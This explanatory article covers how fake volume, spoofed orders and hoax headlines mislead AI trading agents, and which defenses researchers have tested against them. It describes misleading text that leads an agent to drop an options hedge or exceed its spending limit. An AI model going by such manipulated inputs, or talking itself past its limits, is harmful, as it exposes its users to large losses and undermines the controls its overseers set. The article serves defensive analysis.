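Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(signal | sound) / P(signal | unsound)

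The fraction on the right is 6 without fake volume and 1.09 with it. A signal therefore deserves weight only to the extent that it is harder for bad sellers to produce than for good ones. If more than 56% of the creators of unsound tokens buy volume and the creators of sound tokens don't, the fraction drops below 1, and high volume becomes a reason to avoid a token.

A developer who estimates the fraction from last year's data may get 6. But that estimate becomes outdated once agents start buying heavily traded tokens, because creators then have a new reason to fake volume.

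Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this feedback. A decision-maker wants to know a seller's quality, η, but sees only a measurement, x, and gives the seller a score of βx plus a constant. The seller inflates the measurement in proportion to its weight in the score:

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is the seller's ability to game the measurement, and m is how easy the measurement is to game. Because sellers differ in this ability, a larger β makes x a noisier guide to quality. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality and the constant corrects for average inflation, the remaining error, as a share of the variation in quality, is

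(1 − β)² + Kβ⁴

where K combines m² with the variation in gaming ability relative to quality. With K = 0.875, the model gives these results:

| How the decision-maker sets the weight | β | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measurement | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone had a reason to inflate it | 1 | 0.88 |
| Re-estimates until the weight fits the data it produces | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Commits to a lower weight than the data seem to justify | 0.61 | 0.27 |

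Nearly all of the improvement comes from fitting the weight to data that already contain the manipulation. A weight below the best fit helps a little more, but only if sellers respond to the decision-maker using it. One customer's agent is too small to change how much volume people fake, so it should use the weight that fits current data. A broker whose agents serve millions of customers, or a directory that ranks sellers, could reduce faking by committing to a lower weight.

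### Costly signals

An agent should trust a signal that is expensive to fake only if the expense falls more heavily on bad sellers. A $1,000 listing fee fails this test, because a fraudster who expects to take $50,000 will pay it more readily than an honest developer who expects to earn $5,000. Frankel and Kartik point out that manipulation need not destroy any information if better participants can produce the signal more cheaply, a condition from the economist Michael Spence's work on signaling.

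A standing order to buy a token comes closer to meeting this condition. If the token is worthless, its holders will sell to the buyer, who will lose money. Someone who posts the same order for a sound token risks much less. But this signal is useful only after outsiders own much of the supply. Just after launch, the creator may hold nearly all the tokens, so he can offer to buy them without much risk that anyone will sell.

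### Subtracting suspected wash trades

An agent that receives an estimated wash share can subtract that share from the reported volume. In the earlier example of a feed for agents, this left between 37,500 and 75,000 units of real volume. An agent that needs a market of at least 30,000 units can proceed, and one that needs 100,000 should not. An agent that needs 50,000 cannot tell from the volume alone whether the market is large enough, because 50,000 falls within the estimated range.

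This correction works only against wash traders whom the provider's filter catches, and the others keep the full benefit. A fixed discount is weaker still, because a wash trader who knows that agents halve all volume can trade twice as much.

Subtracting suspected wash trades also creates a new way to attack honest tokens if agents avoid any token with a high wash share. At the earlier formula's cost of 0.2% of volume, a rival could spend about $1,000 to add $500,000 of wash trades to a token with $500,000 of real volume, raising its wash share to 50%. An agent can avoid this problem by subtracting the suspected trades without treating them as proof that the token's creator is guilty.

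### Pricing a purchase and resale

Agents often use volume only to estimate whether they could resell what they buy, which they can check more directly in the order book. In the earlier order book, buying 600 units costs $6,032, and selling them immediately to the waiting buyers brings in $5,971, a loss of $61, or 1%, before fees. A thousand wash trades between two accounts would raise the volume but leave that loss unchanged.

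The check also resists some spoofing. The spoofer's order to buy 5,000 units at $9.92 would raise the apparent proceeds by only $2, because better bids fill most of the sale. The order would be much more misleading to an agent selling 3,000 units, since the real orders cover only 1,000.

This is a safer use of the order book than forecasting from it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulated market with 500 traders that bid at random around their own valuations, 500 that traded on differences between price and value, and ten that made short-term forecasts from order-book imbalance. Over 1,160 simulated days with various spoofing settings, spoofing hurt the agents that used the order book, and larger fake orders hurt them more, up to a limit.

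In an automated pool, the check fails if the agent simulates a purchase followed at once by a sale. The sale exactly reverses the purchase, so the agent appears to lose only the fees, however small the pool is. Suppose a pool holds 10 tokens and $100. Ignoring fees, spending $50 buys 3.33 tokens at an average of $15, and selling them immediately returns the $50. But if other people sell first and bring the price back to $10, the agent will get only $25. To account for this, the agent should price the resale using the pool's balances from before its purchase. In a pool with 10,000 tokens and $100,000, the loss on the same $50 purchase would be about five cents.

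The agent should run the simulation from its own wallet, since a token's code can charge ordinary buyers while exempting the issuer. It also needs a slippage limit, which cancels the trade if the price worsens too much before execution. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that too tight a limit makes many transactions fail in volatile markets. No check at purchase can guarantee that the buyers or the pool will still be there later.

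### Comparing sources that do not share a feed

Two independent signals that each multiply the odds by 6 would raise the chance that a token is sound from 20% to 90%. If one of them only repeats the other, the chance rises only to 60%. Two aggregators that add up the same exchange's trades are effectively one source. Comparing different kinds of evidence, such as volume and ratings, is more useful because an attacker has to fake each kind.

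The same person may fake several signals. Suppose that 20 of 100 tokens are sound, and that high volume and good ratings each appear independently in 60% of sound tokens and, without faking, in 10% of unsound ones. Half of the unsound tokens' creators buy both signals. About 7 sound tokens and 40 unsound ones then have both, so a token with both has only a 15% chance of being sound. That is lower than the 21% chance for a high-volume token when the agent checks only volume, because many sound tokens lack one of the signals while every faked token has both. The agent needs at least one piece of evidence that a faker is unlikely to have bought.

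Requiring several sources also excludes honest newcomers. A new token may trade on only one exchange, and a new seller may have no ratings.

### Declining to act

Suppose an agent spends $100 on every token with high volume, gains $30 on each sound one and loses $40 on each unsound one. It should buy only if the chance that the token is sound exceeds 40/70, or 57%. In the example without fake volume, it buys 20 tokens and makes $40. When the creators of half the unsound tokens fake volume, it buys 56 and loses $1,400. An agent that bought no high-volume tokens would give up $40 in the first case to avoid losing $1,400 in the second.

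Declining to trade is less clearly safe when the agent already owns the asset, because the price may keep falling while it waits for better evidence. Language models are also inconsistent about waiting. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested three models on old hoaxes that had moved real markets. After false reports of explosions at the White House and at the Pentagon, GPT-5.6 Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, and 307 of those replies mentioned needing confirmation. Yet it sold in 77% of cases after a headline about an SEC investigation, even though that headline was unsourced and no better confirmed.

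### Keeping losses below the attacker's cost

An attack is unprofitable if it costs more than the attacker can take. In the earlier example, $1 million of fake volume cost about $2,020 a day. If an agent can lose at most $50, nobody will spend that much to deceive it alone. But 41 such agents could lose $2,050 between them, enough to make the attack profitable. With 200 agents, each would have to risk less than about $10 to keep the attack unprofitable.

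An individual agent cannot apply this rule reliably because it doesn't know how many others read the same signal. A broker could set a combined limit for all its customers' agents. But a combined limit would not work against fake payments between a seller's own wallets, because these cost almost nothing and the limit would have to be close to zero. In that case, the limit has to depend on something the seller cannot create for itself.

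### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting payments by the trust that existing agents extend. Each agent can extend a fixed dollar amount of trust to another. A buyer can pay a seller only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity for the payment connect them.

Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest seller, and no other honest agent trusts the seller's group. The seller creates 10,000 accounts that trust one another for $1,000 each and give one another perfect ratings. Every chain from an honest buyer to the group still has to cross one of the two $10 links. At any moment, honest buyers can therefore have at most $20 at risk with the whole group. In general,

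F ≤ C

where F is the amount honest agents could lose at that moment and C is the total trust they extend to dishonest ones.

A smart contract reserves the necessary trust along the chain as it makes the payment, so two buyers cannot use the same $10 at once. The buyer's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved amount:

| Feedback | Reserved trust | New trust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | The buyer trusts the seller directly for the amount of the payment |
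| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | None |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | None |

New sellers can get their first trust from designated agents called TrustRoots by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust they receive. A fraudster who wants to put $100 of honest buyers' money at risk this way has to pay $100 first. But positive feedback adds trust without another fee, so a seller can build a good record with honest service and then start cheating.

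The guarantee depends on the TrustRoots being honest, all payments using one currency and honest buyers reporting on time. It also limits losses only at a single moment, so they can add up over time. If buyers don't notice bad service before the deadline, AgentValve treats their silence as neutral and restores the trust. A group with a $20 limit could then take $20 a day, or $600 over 30 days.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 added Sybil accounts. The amount at risk stayed constant under AgentValve, but it grew in proportion to the number of accounts under two comparison rules that based payment limits on the total number or value of positive reviews. The researchers held the honest agents' trust fixed, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the mathematics. It does not show how easily a fraudster could persuade honest agents to extend more trust.

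AgentValve did less well in a test of ordinary use. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 owners and 1,628 links from six months of Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents, treating every past transfer as satisfactory. They then sampled 100 payments of at most about $12 between connected owners. AgentValve refused half of them, even when it could use up to eight chains per payment, each up to ten links long. The network lacked the capacity for 44% of the payments, so AgentValve would have had to refuse those however long the chains were. With the same settings, it accepted all the sampled payments in a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents.

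Approving a payment on Ethereum over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents. That is acceptable for a $12 purchase but not for the one-cent payments common on x402, unless the system runs on a cheaper blockchain.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents. With chains of up to ten links, the published upper bound on this damage is $9 of trust for each dollar they pay to honest sellers. They can also tie up trust temporarily by repeatedly making payments and withholding feedback until the deadline.

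### Limits outside the model

A language model that accepts a false signal may also accept a reason to exceed its own spending limit, so the limit is more reliable if separate software or the broker enforces it. Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, using a framework called FARSIGHT. They found that none of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. One widely used design, TradingAgents, took over four minutes per decision.

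Seven of the designs had public code, and none of it enforced a position limit or stop-loss outside the model. (A stop-loss is an order to sell once a loss reaches a set level.) The paper for one of them, QuantAgent, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that its code doesn't contain. These are research prototypes that can't place orders by themselves, so the missing limits become dangerous only when someone connects the code to a broker.

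Systems that people can already trade with do somewhat better. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 agents and broker interfaces for trading options. Of the 22 that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade. None of the 26 authenticated its text sources or compared market data across sources.

A limit on order size is not enough for options. In one example, an agent sells a contract that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell 100 shares at $95. It receives $100 overall and can lose at most $400. If misleading text persuades the agent to drop the second contract as a waste of money, it can lose $9,900 while selling the same number of contracts. Only four of the 22 systems calculated and enforced a maximum loss before the trade, and 13 of the 26 could reach an unlimited loss.

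### Halts and loss limits in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena also measured the effect of such limits in a simulated market for one stock worth $100. They asked three language models for trading decisions in 108 situations, three times each, then simulated up to 800 agents that followed the resulting probabilities. Each agent had 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes.

Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100, so a program that sold 200 shares a second would push the price down by about $2.50 before purchases balanced its sales. The researchers tested such a program, a larger one modeled on the 2010 Flash Crash, and a fake headline about an SEC investigation.

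They then added three controls. An automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. A news check prevented agents from acting on a headline without a second source. The table shows the average largest fall below $100, with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek V4 Flash's decisions.

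| Controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Flash Crash program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The news check worked perfectly against the headline because the headline was designed to have no second source. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, as it might if another outlet copied the story, the market still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. The check did not help against the sell programs, because the agents were reacting to prices rather than news.

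The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on how it works. When a 3% stop-loss replaced the instruction to stop trading, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each sale lowered the price and pushed other agents past their limits.

The automatic halt also interrupted ordinary trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and a similar group following Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Since the agents' own trades could set off a halt, an attacker could presumably trigger one deliberately to keep agents out of the market.

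These results have little bearing on the most common use of wash trading, which is to make agents buy. The halt is triggered only by falling prices, so it would not stop agents from rushing to buy a token whose price and volume were rising. A position limit would cap how much each agent bought, and a loss limit would take effect only after the price had fallen.

### Which defenses researchers have tested against fake activity

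| Defense | What researchers tested it against | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentValve | Simulated Sybil accounts | Partly: the researchers built worst cases by hand |
| The copy-trading system of Luo and colleagues | Past trades in coins with manipulative bots | No |
| The cap on waiting orders in TradeGauntlet | Simulated spoofing | Yes |
| Automatic halts, hard limits and news checks | A fake headline and large real sales, simulated | No |
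| An aggregator that compares several analysts' reports | Fake news and fake indicator readings | No |
| Subtracting a wash share, or pricing a resale at the agent's own size | No published test of an agent's decisions found | – |

TradeGauntlet's cap restrains the spoofer but does not help an agent that reads false orders. The table therefore has no test of a trading agent defending itself against wash trades or spoofing by an attacker who could respond to the defense.

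A fair test of a defense would put the agent in a market where its own orders move prices, then run the same sessions with and without staged trades. The attacker should have a fixed budget, know how the defense works and be able to try many strategies. Researchers should score the best of these in markets that neither side used for practice, and report the attacker's spending next to the agent's losses, because a defense succeeds if it makes attacks unprofitable, even if it misses some of them.

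The fakes should also be new. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the original White House hoax, which named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the message as a known hoax. When they changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%.

Nandi and colleagues score detection, prevention and harm to legitimate trading separately, partly because a count of zero alerts can be meaningless. Their order cap was stricter than one detector's threshold, so the detector could never raise an alert while the cap was in force.

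An agent that never trades would pass any test that counts only successful attacks. The test should also include genuine surges in volume and sound new tokens, and count how many the agent wrongly rejects. When manipulation is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most alerts wrong. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 trading sessions involve spoofing, and that a detector catches all 100 of them but also flags 15% of honest sessions, as TradeGauntlet's detector did for a large market maker. It would raise 1,585 alerts, of which about 6% would be correct.
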